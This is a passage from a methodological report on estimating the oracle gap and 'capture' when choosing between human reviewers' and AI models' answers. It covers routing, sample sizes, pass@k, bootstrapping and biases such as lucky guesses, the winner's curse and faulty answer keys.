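### Capture, and choosing who answers

*Capture* is the net gain divided by the oracle gap. On the programming problems it was 69% for the public tests, 30% for the same-family model, 23% for the generated tests and 17% for the other model-based selector. Hu, however, uses the word for the share of recoverable cases corrected, before subtracting any harm. By that definition, capture would be 59% for the same-family model.

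The net version is the same as the "fraction of the gap closed" measure used in algorithm selection. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the same ratio as "oracle-gap recovery" and uses it to decide what to improve. If the gap is large and the ratio is low, the selector is the bottleneck. If the ratio is high, a better selector would add little, and the pool needs better answers.

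Capture can be negative. On GPQA-Diamond, the same-family selector lost 10 answers when the most it could have gained was 18, so its capture was −56%. Capture is also unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of 18 answers, one more right answer changes it by more than 5 percentage points.

Hu applies the same ratio to *routing*, which means choosing one of several models to answer a question before any of them has answered it. The ratio divides the router's gain over a default model by the gain of an oracle that always sends the question to a model that will get it right. Hu tried two standard kinds of router, logistic regression and a random forest.

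| Task | Default model | Oracle router | Capture, logistic regression | Capture, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 64.93% | 69.48% | 0 | 0.29 |
| MATH | 46.80% | 60.00% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.94% | 66.16% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The zero came from a router that sent every question to the default model. The 0.91 may have come from a router that sent every question to another model that was much better at mathematics. Such a router could get most of the way to the oracle without learning anything about individual questions. The best single model would be a fairer baseline, and Crosse and colleagues' selectors gained nothing over it. Hu presents the routing results as descriptive and keeps them apart from the main evidence, partly because the records of which model was the default were incomplete.

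A more controlled comparison suggests that routing works when a visible feature of the question shows which model will do well. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) studied models that answer questions about geometry diagrams in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They counted a problem as covered if a model's success rate on it was at least 10%, and they measured every gain relative to the best single model. When they artificially gave models different strengths that depended on a fixed feature of the question, a router captured 0.079 of the 0.146 gap, or 54%. When the models differed only in the random seed used in training, none of the routers produced a detectable gain.

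They also derived a formula for the gain that is close to Hu's. In their formula, the gain equals the oracle gap minus the product of the share of problems where the choice of model matters and the router's error rate on those problems. Hu's version is more useful to a team that wants to know what its selector is doing wrong, because it separates missed corrections from new mistakes.

### Applying the terms to a human reviewer

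Hu tested only software selectors, but the terms also make sense for a person who reviews a model's answers and decides whether to keep them.

| Term | Meaning for a human reviewer |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of cases on which she forms a judgement she could act on |
| Quality | Of the recoverable model errors she reviews, the share she corrects |
| Harm | Of the right model answers she reviews, the share she replaces with wrong ones |

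The formula follows from these definitions, whoever chooses the final answer. If a team records the model's answer, the reviewer's own answer, the final answer and the correct answer, it can calculate the gain exactly as Hu did, as long as the final answer is always either the model's or the reviewer's.

Hu's measured rates do not carry over to human reviewers in the same way, and neither does the software's rule of keeping the first answer when no program passed a test. A reviewer who is unsure may guess, or may feel that she ought to change something. Her quality and harm may also drift as she gets tired or as errors become rare, whereas a test gives the same result on the same program every time. Measuring the size of these effects requires data from people.

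Coverage is also harder to observe in a person. If a reviewer approves a case after two seconds, the team could count it as reviewed with poor quality or as not reviewed. A team that is unsure how carefully its reviewers read should start with the effective rates, which are the same either way.

Researchers on human-AI decision-making already measure something very similar. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a more exact scheme that they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. A person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Two rates summarise the result:

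- *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong.
- *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right.

When the AI is the reference, relative self-reliance equals the formula's quality term if the reviewer checks every case. Harm comes from the cases where she should have switched to the AI's answer but did not. Harm is lower than the rate at which she fails to switch when she should, because it is a share of all the AI's right answers, including the many she also got right.

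Suppose that in the running example the person keeps her own answer in 70 of the 100 cases where only she was right, and switches in 120 of the 150 where only the AI was right. Compared with the AI alone, the team corrects 70 errors and spoils 30 right answers, a gain of 4 points. Quality is 70%, and harm is 30 out of 850, or 3.5%. Compared with the human alone, it corrects 120 errors and spoils 30 right answers, a gain of 9 points. The team scores 89% in both comparisons. A study that reports only how much people improved after seeing the AI's advice is reporting the gain over the human alone.

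Von Felten and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI when the two agreed from the start. This doesn't matter much for a team that only selects between the person's answer and the AI's, since choosing between two identical answers cannot change the score.

Quality and harm may be hard to improve separately in people. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted or without a direct answer. These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally also less likely to follow right advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling right advice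 from wrong, and only on the logic questions.

When the AI is the reference, relying on it less across the board raises both quality and harm. In the running example, if a warning led the person to keep her own answer 10 percentage points more often in both kinds of disagreement, she would correct 10 more of the AI's errors but spoil 15 more of its right answers. The team's score would fall even though over-reliance had gone down.

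Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after a planted error (21%). Counting objections would therefore make these reviewers look much better than examining their revised ratings would.

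The rate of objections alone would be a problem if someone acted on all of them. At EduPanel's rates, a reviewer who checked all 1,000 answers in the running example would object to 66 of the AI's 150 wrong answers and to 85 of its 850 right ones. The harm from those 85 objections would depend on how they were handled.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows how much can depend on that step, using language models in place of people. One model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model then revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own work, it detected more errors than any other reviewer did, but it also rejected 35% of the right answers and produced no significant gain. Its revisions spoiled only 3 of the 18 right answers it had rejected and left the other 15 unchanged. Although this is revision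 rather than selection, the lesson for measuring harm is the same. The harm rate was low because the model usually kept a right answer even after it was rejected, and a rule that every rejected answer must change would have removed that protection.

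## How to estimate the gap before deployment

A team can estimate the oracle gap from answers that people and the model give separately to the same sample of cases. The team doesn't need an interface or a rule for settling disagreements, but it does need an answer key for at least part of the sample. The key is often the most expensive part, so the team should start with a check that doesn't require one.

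### A check without an answer key

A case is recoverable only if the human and the model give different answers. The gap over either of them therefore cannot exceed the *disagreement rate*, the share of cases where their answers differ.

The oracle gap over the better side, whether human or AI, is at most half the disagreement rate. The gap equals the share of cases where only the human is right or the share where only the AI is right, whichever is smaller, and the two shares together cannot exceed the disagreement rate. If people and the model disagree on 4% of cases, choosing between their answers can raise the better side's score by at most 2 percentage points.

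On yes-or-no questions, two different answers cannot both be wrong, so the disagreement rate can reveal more. As Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, point out, the disagreement rate $D$ is then the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of questions that both sides get wrong. Combined with the earlier formula for the gap, this gives

$$\text{gap over the better side} = \frac{D - |e_H - e_M|}{2}.$$

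If all 1,000 questions in the running example were yes-or-no, the human and the AI would disagree on 25% of them. Their error rates are 20% and 15%, so the gap is (25 − 5)/2 = 10 points, as before. The team could take the error rates from past records of similar cases and the disagreement rate from new, unmarked cases. But the result depends heavily on the error rates. If the human's true error rate were 24% and the disagreement rate stayed the same, the gap would be 8 points.

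The check also works for a pool of several answers from one model. The limit is then the share of pools that contain at least two different answers, and it is not halved when the reference is the first answer. In Hu's graduate-level science pools, most of which held five identical answers, the limit was 12.46 points, about four times the actual gap.

A low disagreement rate can therefore justify stopping, but a high one does not show that there is much to gain, because the AI might be right every time the two differ. The team should also compare answers by meaning rather than wording, because counting "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers makes the limit needlessly high.

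### Collecting the data

If the disagreement rate leaves enough room, the team can measure the gap as follows.

1. Choose the reference and write down the scoring rule before looking at any results. The rule should cover blank answers, refusals and partly right answers.
2. Draw cases at random from the work the system will do. Textbook questions or memorable cases from the archive may have a very different gap.
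3. Obtain a trustworthy answer key that does not rely on either side's answers, such as later outcomes or the verdict of experts who have seen neither.
4. Run the model as it will run in deployment, with the same version, instructions, tools and sampling settings. Hu stresses that the gap depends on all of these together with the task.
5. Ask people like the future reviewers to answer the same cases, with the information and time they would have at work. Collect their answers before they see the model's, since Shi and colleagues found fewer corrections among people who had seen the model's suggestions.
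6. Mark both sets of answers and fill in the four cells, as in the running example.
7. Calculate the gap and its margin of error.
8. Repeat the calculation for each subgroup that the team could treat differently, such as each type of question.

It takes little effort to record each person's confidence and response time as well. If the gap is large, the team will need evidence for choosing between the answers, and these are obvious candidates.

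Splitting the sample into subgroups makes each estimate less precise. If 400 cases fall evenly into eight types, each type has only 50, and a measured gap of 10 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The team should name the few subgroups it cares about in advance and draw extra cases for them. When it combines the subgroups into an overall figure, it should weight each by its share of the real work.

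### How many cases the team needs

With a fixed reference, every case counts as 1 if it is recoverable and 0 if it is not, and the gap is the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model testing, gives the standard error of such an average. For a gap $g$ measured on $n$ independent cases, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. If 40 of 400 cases are recoverable, the gap is 10 points with a standard error of 1.5, so the interval runs from about 7 to 13 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

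| Measured gap | Margin with 100 cases | With 400 cases | With 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | ±4.3 | ±2.1 | ±1.4 |
| 10 points | ±5.9 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| 20 points | ±7.8 | ±3.9 | ±2.5 |

The oracle selector's score and the reference's score rise and fall together because they come from the same cases, which is why Miller recommends using the case-by-case differences. If a team instead calculated a separate margin for each score and combined them as if the scores came from different cases, the margin would be ±4.1 points instead of ±2.9, given 400 cases and the running example's accuracies.

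The formula is unreliable when there are very few recoverable cases. If there are none, it gives a margin of zero, even though the true gap could be above zero. The team can instead use $3/n$ as an approximate 95% upper limit on the gap, which is 3 points after 100 cases or 1 point after 300. This works because, with a true gap of $g$, the chance of finding no recoverable case in $n$ is $(1-g)^n$, which falls to 5% when $g$ is about $3/n$. When there are only a few recoverable cases, the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, is a better choice. For 2 recoverable cases in 100, it runs from about 0.6 to 7 points, while the simple formula gives a lower end below zero.

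Showing that a finished system beats the reference can take more data than measuring the gap, because the system corrects some errors but introduces others. Suppose it corrects errors in 7% of cases and introduces them in 3%, a net gain of 4 percentage points. By Miller's sample-size formula, the team would need about 480 cases for an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level.

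Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, gives a similar figure for a constructed pair of machine classifiers whose combination was truly 5 points better than the better one alone. A rule for combining their messages came close to its best possible accuracy with only 32 labelled cases. But if the combination had to be proven better before it was switched on, it would have passed the test only 6% of the time with 32 cases, and 90% with 512. A sample large enough to build a good selector may therefore be far too small to show that the selector works.

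### Repeated runs and repeated people

Running a model three times on 200 questions produces 600 results, but they aren't independent, because a question that is recoverable in one run is more likely to be recoverable in the next. Treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small.

Miller gives examples of this effect from related questions rather than repeated runs. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was almost twice as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

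Hu avoids this problem on the programming tasks by keeping all the runs of a task together when calculating the intervals. For the science questions, Hu instead reports the range across runs and argues that 594 results, from three runs of 198 questions, were enough to identify the 3.03-point gap. The margin would be ±1.4 points if those results were independent, and ±2.4 points if every question were recoverable in all three runs or in none. The true margin is probably in between, so the gap is small either way, but the estimate is less precise than it would be with 594 independent results.

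Differences between people create the same problem. Suppose that five reviewers each answer 100 different cases and can correct the model on 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 of them. The overall gap is 10 points, and the simple formula gives a margin of ±2.6 points. That is about right if the team will employ exactly these five people. If it plans to hire others like them, its sample is only five people, and a margin calculated from the differences between them is nearly ±8 points. Giving the same five people more cases would do little to reduce that margin.

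A bootstrap can allow for both kinds of repetition. It imitates drawing a new sample by drawing repeatedly from the one the team has. When several people have answered the same cases, the steps are:

1. Draw as many cases as there are in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the model's runs on a case together.
2. Draw as many people as took part, in the same way.
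3. Count each human answer once for every combination of its case and its author. If the case came up twice and the person three times, her answer counts six times.
4. Recalculate the gap. If the reference is the better of human and model, choose it again from the new draw.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This double drawing tends to make the interval somewhat too wide. If each case has only one human answer, the team can draw only people and keep all of each person's cases. Guo and colleagues drew whole participants 10,000 times this way because each participant appeared in several human-model pairs. With as few as five people, however, a bootstrap interval is usually too narrow, and the only real remedy is to recruit more people.

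Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, so a team can use the simple formula if it has one model run per case and a different person for each case. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, has built-in calculations for paired and grouped data.

### Pools of several answers from one model

When the pool holds several answers from one model, the gap depends on their number, $k$. The oracle selector's score is the chance that at least one of the $k$ answers is right, which researchers call pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave the standard way to estimate pass@k.

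The team could generate exactly $k$ answers per question and check whether any is right, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number, $n$, and count the right ones, $c$. They then work out what share of all the possible groups of $k$ answers contains at least one right answer. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ answers from $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these pick only wrong ones, so the estimate for one question is

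$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right twice, and the team wants to estimate the chance that a pool of five answers includes at least one right answer. There are 252 possible groups of five, of which 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Each group is a fair sample of five answers from the model, so averaging over all the groups introduces no bias and uses all ten answers.

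If the model is right 20% of the time, calculating the chance that five answers include a right one as 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, gives an estimate that is too low on average. This calculation amounts to drawing from the ten answers with replacement, so it can draw the same wrong answer more than once. Chen and colleagues found that some of the bias remained even when the number of answers was more than five times the pool size.

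The team averages the estimate over all its questions and subtracts the reference's score. The table shows this calculation for four questions that a model has answered ten times each, with a single answer as the reference.

| Right answers out of 10 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 77.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
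| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 75% |
| Oracle gap | 0 points | 9.4 points | 22.4 points | 35 points |

All of the growth comes from the two questions that the model sometimes gets right. The question with one right answer adds the most between pools of five and ten, but a selector would have to find that answer among nine wrong ones. A team should therefore estimate the gap at the pool size it plans to use. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one version of Codex solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt and 77.5% with the best of 100. Choosing the attempt with the highest average probability under the model raised the one-attempt rate to 44.5%, which closed about a sixth of the 40-point gap.

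Temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, also affects the measured gap. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A team that raises the temperature to get a more varied pool should still use its normal low-temperature answer as the reference. Otherwise, the worse first answers at the higher temperature will inflate the measured gap.

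The same formula works for people. If five people answer a case and two are right, a randomly chosen person has a 40% chance of being right, and a randomly chosen pair has a 70% chance of including at least one person who is right. The gap from adding one person or two is the average of the corresponding chance over all cases, counting zero wherever the model was already right.

### When human answers or the key are expensive

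A team that already has an answer key can skip most of the human work. When the model is the reference, only its errors can be recoverable, so the team can mark the model first and then have people answer only the cases it got wrong. In the running example, this takes 150 human answers instead of 1,000, and the margin on the 10-point gap is still ±1.9 points. If people answered 150 cases chosen at random, the margin would be ±4.8 points.

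The team should mix in some cases that the model got right, for example another 150, without telling people which are which. Otherwise people may guess that the obvious answer is always wrong. The extra cases also show how often people are wrong where the model is right, which the team needs to know to estimate harm. People may still behave differently if the mixture is much harder than their normal work.

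If the answer key is the expensive part, the team can collect both sets of answers and have an expert mark only the disagreements. Suppose that in the running example the two sides gave different wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions that both got wrong. They then disagreed on 270 questions, and marking those will identify all 100 recoverable cases. It will also show which side is better, since agreements add equally to both scores. If the team can afford only 100 verdicts, it can mark a random 100 of the 270 disagreements and estimate the gap by multiplying the share that are recoverable by the disagreement rate. The margin is then about ±2.8 points, compared with ±5.9 for 100 questions drawn at random from the whole set.

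A pilot can sometimes give a team reason to end the project early. Suppose the team needs a gap of at least 5 points to justify the cost. If a pilot of 100 cases finds one recoverable case or none, the 95% upper limit is below 5 points and the team can stop. The team is unlikely to stop by mistake when the gap is large, because with a true gap of 10 points, only about 1 in 3,000 such pilots would find one recoverable case or none.

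Using existing records may take even less work. A hospital or bank that has not yet introduced AI may have years of unaided decisions, some with known outcomes. The team can run the model on the original inputs and fill in the four cells without collecting new answers. It must give the model only what was known at the time and check that no earlier software influenced the decisions. Outcomes may also be missing for a systematic reason. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. The gap may also have changed since the records were made.

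With a fixed budget of human answers, it is usually better to cover more cases than to ask several people about each one. If questions range evenly from impossible to certain, as Miller assumes in an illustrative calculation, 600 answers spread over 600 cases would measure people's accuracy with a standard error of 2.0 points, while three answers to each of 200 cases would give 2.6 points. Several raters per case make sense when cases with an answer key are scarce, or when the team plans to use a majority vote. A team that plans to use a vote should measure the gap with the vote as the human answer, because a vote's errors differ from a single person's.

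### Predicting how the team will perform

The gap is a limit, but a team would rather know how accurate the combination will be. Guo and colleagues try to predict this from the human's and the model's accuracies, the correlation between their errors, and how well each one's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They tested their theory on images in 16 categories that 145 people and 20 models had labelled. Across 4,000 human-model pairs, the predicted and observed accuracies had a correlation of 0.94 and differed by 2.1 points on average.

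An error of 2.1 points is large, because pairs that the theory expected to benefit gained only 4.2 points on average. The high correlation may also come largely from differences in the pairs' individual accuracies, which make any reasonable prediction correlate well with the results. The theory covers rules for combining answers and confidence, and does not apply to people discussing a case with a model.

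Guo and colleagues' formula for the best achievable accuracy can predict a gain larger than the oracle gap, even though no method of choosing between the two answers could achieve such a gain. For the earlier pair, with accuracies of 82% and 85%, the gap is 12.3 points when errors are independent. If yes and no are equally common and neither side favours either answer, the formula gives a gain of about 13.5 points. Guo and colleagues are right to advise measuring the error correlation before deployment, but a team should not rely on a predicted gain larger than the gap it has measured.

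*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information the AI's confidence adds to what a person's own decision already reveals. Across four tasks in an existing dataset, where people gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's advice, this measure predicted how much the advice reduced their errors. Four tasks is a small sample. The comparison was also with the person alone, so a team that already has the model still wouldn't know whether adding people would improve on it.

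An easier approach uses separate records of the person's and the model's answers. For each possible answer, it multiplies the model's probability for that answer by how often the person responds as she did when that answer is correct. This assumes that, among cases with the same correct answer, the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The language-model studies described earlier suggest that this assumption is often wrong for people and models.

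Salahshour tested a similar assumption on pairs of machine classifiers. In a task with 219 text categories, Salahshour used predictions from separate measurements to recommend 64 teams, and all of them did worse than the best single classifier. The predicted gain averaged 1.7 points, but the teams lost an average of 6.2. Each classifier could send only a short message to a separate program that chose the category, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about human teams.

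A constructed example from the same paper shows why separate measurements are never enough. Two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question using the same clue, which is right 90% of the time. Each also sees a random bit that is useless by itself. If the two bits are unrelated, no combination of the classifiers beats either one alone. But if the bits match whenever the clue is right and differ whenever it is wrong, a combination can correct every error. Each classifier's accuracy and confidence are the same in both cases.

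The two classifiers also give the same answer every time, so their disagreement rate and oracle gap are both zero, even when combining their evidence could give perfect accuracy. The gain comes from pooling evidence rather than choosing between answers, so the check at the start of this section cannot detect it.

Measuring both sides on the same cases worked better, though not perfectly. Salahshour used recordings from sensors worn by four people to predict whether teams of classifiers would beat the best single classifier on four new people. All six predictions got the direction right, but five were losses, so always predicting a loss would have been right five times out of six. The one predicted gain was 4.8 points, but the actual gain was 0.04.

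A team also needs an answer key, because the answers alone don't determine the gap. If a human and a model disagree on 25% of yes-or-no questions, the gap over the more accurate of the two could be anything from zero to 12.5 points. Some statistical methods estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement among three or more answerers, but the standard versions assume independent errors, and the gap depends on how far that assumption fails. Hu mentions label-free estimation as a promising way to judge the reliability of generated tests, but the July preprint does not provide a method.

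Once the gap looks large enough, the team can run a small pilot in which people work with the model. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the minimum share of people who do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone, even when each person works only with the AI or only without it. Suppose 70% of people with the AI reach some level of profit, 30% of similar people reach it alone, and the AI alone does not reach it. Then at least 40% of people must do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone. Using a bound of this kind in an inventory game with 69 participants, Baek and colleagues estimated that this minimum share was 30% to 60%, depending on the version of the game.

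## What makes the estimate too high or too low

The margins of error in the previous section cover only chance variation in which cases and people end up in the sample, and they shrink as the team collects more data. But other errors, such as those from a faulty answer key or a pool full of guesses, distort the gap as much on 100,000 cases as on 1,000, and the narrower interval makes the wrong figure look more certain.

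### Lucky guesses

Suppose an AI scores 80% on a test with four options per question, and a team pairs it with a person who picks her answers at random. She will be right on about a quarter of the questions the AI gets wrong, so the oracle gap is 20% × 1/4, or 5 percentage points. The team can't use those correct answers, because nobody can tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones.

Guessing produces a larger gap when there are fewer options or more guesses. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the gaps are:

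| Options per question | One random guess | Five guesses | Ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 points | 19.4 points | 20.0 points |
| 4 | 5.0 points | 15.3 points | 18.9 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 8.2 points | 13.0 points |

The same thing happens when a team draws many answers from one model. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers had only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, a small language model answered every problem correctly at least once.

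One proposed measure counts a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the attempts are right. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the same model solved 14.9% when a fifth of its attempts had to be right, but only 1.1% when four fifths did. After the most successful form of extra training, those figures rose to 33.6% and 23.3%. A team can use a threshold like this to calculate the gap, but it would be too strict if the team can check answers reliably. With good software tests, for example, one correct program in ten attempts is still useful because the tests can identify it.

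For a human partner, the simplest baseline is the gap a random guesser would produce. In the running example, the AI gets 15% of the questions wrong. If each question had four options, a guesser would get a quarter of those right, which gives a gap of 3.75 points. The measured gap was 10 points, so the human did better than chance.

Subtracting the full 3.75 points would go too far, because it assumes that she guessed on every question the AI got wrong. If she knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, the share she knew is

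$$\frac{\text{her accuracy on the AI's errors} - 1/m}{1 - 1/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of options. Her accuracy on those questions was two thirds, so she knew five ninths of the answers. This leaves a gap of 8.3 points from knowledge and 1.7 from luck. The formula assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting. If people fall for a plausible wrong option, they do worse than chance when they don't know the answer, and the formula removes too much.

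A guesser who picks each option equally often is also the wrong baseline when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and an AI misses 10 of them and flags 40 legitimate ones. A reviewer who approves every payment without looking is right on all 40 false alarms, which gives an oracle gap of 4 points.

The team can detect this by shuffling the reviewer's answers among the cases and recalculating the gap many times. Shuffling preserves how often she gives each answer but breaks any link between her answers and the cases. For the reviewer who approves everything, the shuffled gap is also 4 points, so her answers contain no information about individual payments.

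### Luck that looks like expertise

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. If each answers once, at least one is right 75% of the time, so the oracle gap is 25 points. This is the most a system could gain by choosing between the written answers. But a team that wants to send each question to the better model for it would gain nothing, because the two models are equally good on every question. Treating a lucky success as a strength is an example of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy measurements to be too high.

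Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, calculated the two limits separately for 21 language models on 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question perfectly gave 54% fewer errors than using the best single model on each benchmark. Choosing perfectly among the models' finished answers gave 82% fewer. They found that estimating the first limit from ten or fewer answers per model could overstate accuracy by up to 8.7%. The bias grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of answers from each.

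Cakiroglu and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of a gap is due to luck. They trained five copies of a model that differed only in the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each copy to 240 geometry problems. Choosing the best copy for each problem appeared to add 11.3 points to the share of problems solved at least 10% of the time, compared with the best single copy. When they randomly reassigned each problem's 80 right-or-wrong marks among the five copies, which erased any real differences between them, the average gap was still 9.6 points.

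In a second check, choosing the best copy on half of the answers and scoring it on the other half gave a similar result, with a gap of only 2.0 points. With 64 answers per copy, the original gap fell to 5.8 points, and random dealing reproduced 4.7 of those points.

The copies may still have differed in what they were good at, because in simulations with 16 answers per copy, the test detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time. It did find real differences between two models trained heavily on different kinds of problem, where the gap was 5.4 points and random dealing produced a gap of 3.2.

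Luck probably matters less when the models are very different. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares nine models on 5,000 questions. Its oracle scored 82.7% when each model answered once, and close to that when each model answered ten times and was counted as correct if most of its answers were correct. Two answers from each model are still useful if a team can't collect ten. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) treats an accuracy advantage as noise if it reverses when the models are run again.

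The winner's curse also affects a team choosing among reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers can each correct the AI on 10% of cases, and the team tests each on 100 cases. The best of them will typically appear to correct about 16%. If the team hires her, it should still expect her to correct only 10%. It can test her again on new cases before relying on her figure. The same applies to a type of case the team picks because its gap looks large.

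### Wrong answer keys

On a yes-or-no question, a wrong key turns every right answer into a wrong one and vice versa. A question that only the AI got right then looks like a recoverable case, while a truly recoverable case disappears. If the key is wrong at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions, the measured gap over the AI is

$$(1-\varepsilon) \times P(\text{only the human right}) + \varepsilon \times P(\text{only the AI right}).$$

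In the running example, an answer key with 5% errors would change the gap only from 10 points to 10.25. The errors matter far more when the AI is very accurate. Suppose the AI scores 99% and the human 80%, and only the human is right on 0.5% of questions while only the AI is right on 19.5%. The same 5% error rate would raise the measured gap from 0.5 to 1.45 points, and the AI would actually be right in two thirds of the cases where the human appeared to correct it.

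Errors in an answer key are often systematic. If the people who wrote the key make the same mistakes as the reviewers, every shared mistake that the AI avoids counts as a correction by the reviewer. Such mistakes on 3% of cases would add 3 points to the gap. If the key's writers instead accepted some of the AI's wrong answers, the gap would be too small, because those answers would count as correct.

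Errors can be common even in a carefully made test. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very difficult problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review was under way. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the models' rankings were similar afterwards but that scores were higher across the board.

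Epoch AI was not measuring an oracle gap. Wrong keys on such problems would more likely hide recoverable cases than create them, because the answer to a hard mathematics problem can be almost anything and a wrong key will usually match nobody's answer. If only one of two models had solved the problem, both would be marked wrong and the recoverable case would not be counted. Similar rankings also do little to show that an estimate of the gap is accurate, because the gap depends on the marks on individual questions.

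Marking software can cause the same problem. Hu had to leave one programming result out of the breakdown of corrections and harm because the selected program had passed even though the stored marks for all five candidates showed time-outs or other software failures. If the software cannot read a right answer from the AI and marks it wrong, a person who gives the same answer in a readable form will appear to have corrected the AI, although the team could get the same improvement by fixing the software.

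An expert can correct the key by rechecking only the cases where the human and the AI disagree, without knowing who gave which answer or what the key says. The expert should check all of these cases, not just the apparent corrections. Checking only the apparent corrections would remove false ones but miss real corrections hidden by errors in the key, so the estimated gap would be too low.

### Cases where experts disagree

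Experts sometimes disagree about the answer, so there is no error to fix. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases are judgement calls on which experts split evenly, and that the answer key records the opinion of one expert chosen at random. If the human and the AI disagree on half of these cases, the key will match the human's answer on about 25. This adds about 2.5 points to the gap, and with a different expert it would have been a different 25 cases.

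One remedy is to have one expert act as the oracle and another mark the results. On the evenly split cases, the second expert will reject the first one's choice as often as she accepts it, so the false gain averages zero. Och and colleagues did something similar with translations, and their oracle's score fell sharply when different human references were used for choosing and for scoring. The estimate will be slightly too low if the first expert makes mistakes.

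The team also needs to decide what it means by "correct". For a loan, it could mean that the customer repaid or that the decision followed the bank's rules. A reviewer may be better than the AI by one standard and worse by the other. If several answers are acceptable, the answer key should list them all. Otherwise, a person who prefers a different acceptable answer will appear to be correcting the AI.

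### Choosing the reference from the same data

The estimated gap over the better of human and AI is too low on average when a team uses the same sample to find out which is better and to measure the gap. The side with the higher measured score got it partly through luck in that sample, so its score tends to be too high. The oracle's measured score has no such bias, so subtracting the inflated score from it makes the gap too small. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) state this result for a pool of any number of models in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*.

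The bias is largest when the human and the AI are equally accurate. Suppose each is right on 10% of cases where the other is wrong, so the true gap is 10 points. In samples of 100 cases, one will usually be ahead by chance, so the measured gap will average about 8.2 points. The average rises to 9.1 with 400 cases and 9.4 with 1,000. In the running example, the AI is truly 5 points better, so the bias is about 0.4 points with 100 cases and negligible with 1,000.

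The simplest remedy is to fix the reference in advance, which is easy if the team already uses the AI and only wants to know what people would add. Otherwise, the team can choose the reference on half of the cases and measure the gap on the other half. If people and the AI perform almost equally well, the team may choose the slightly worse one, and the gap will then be slightly larger than it would be over the better one.

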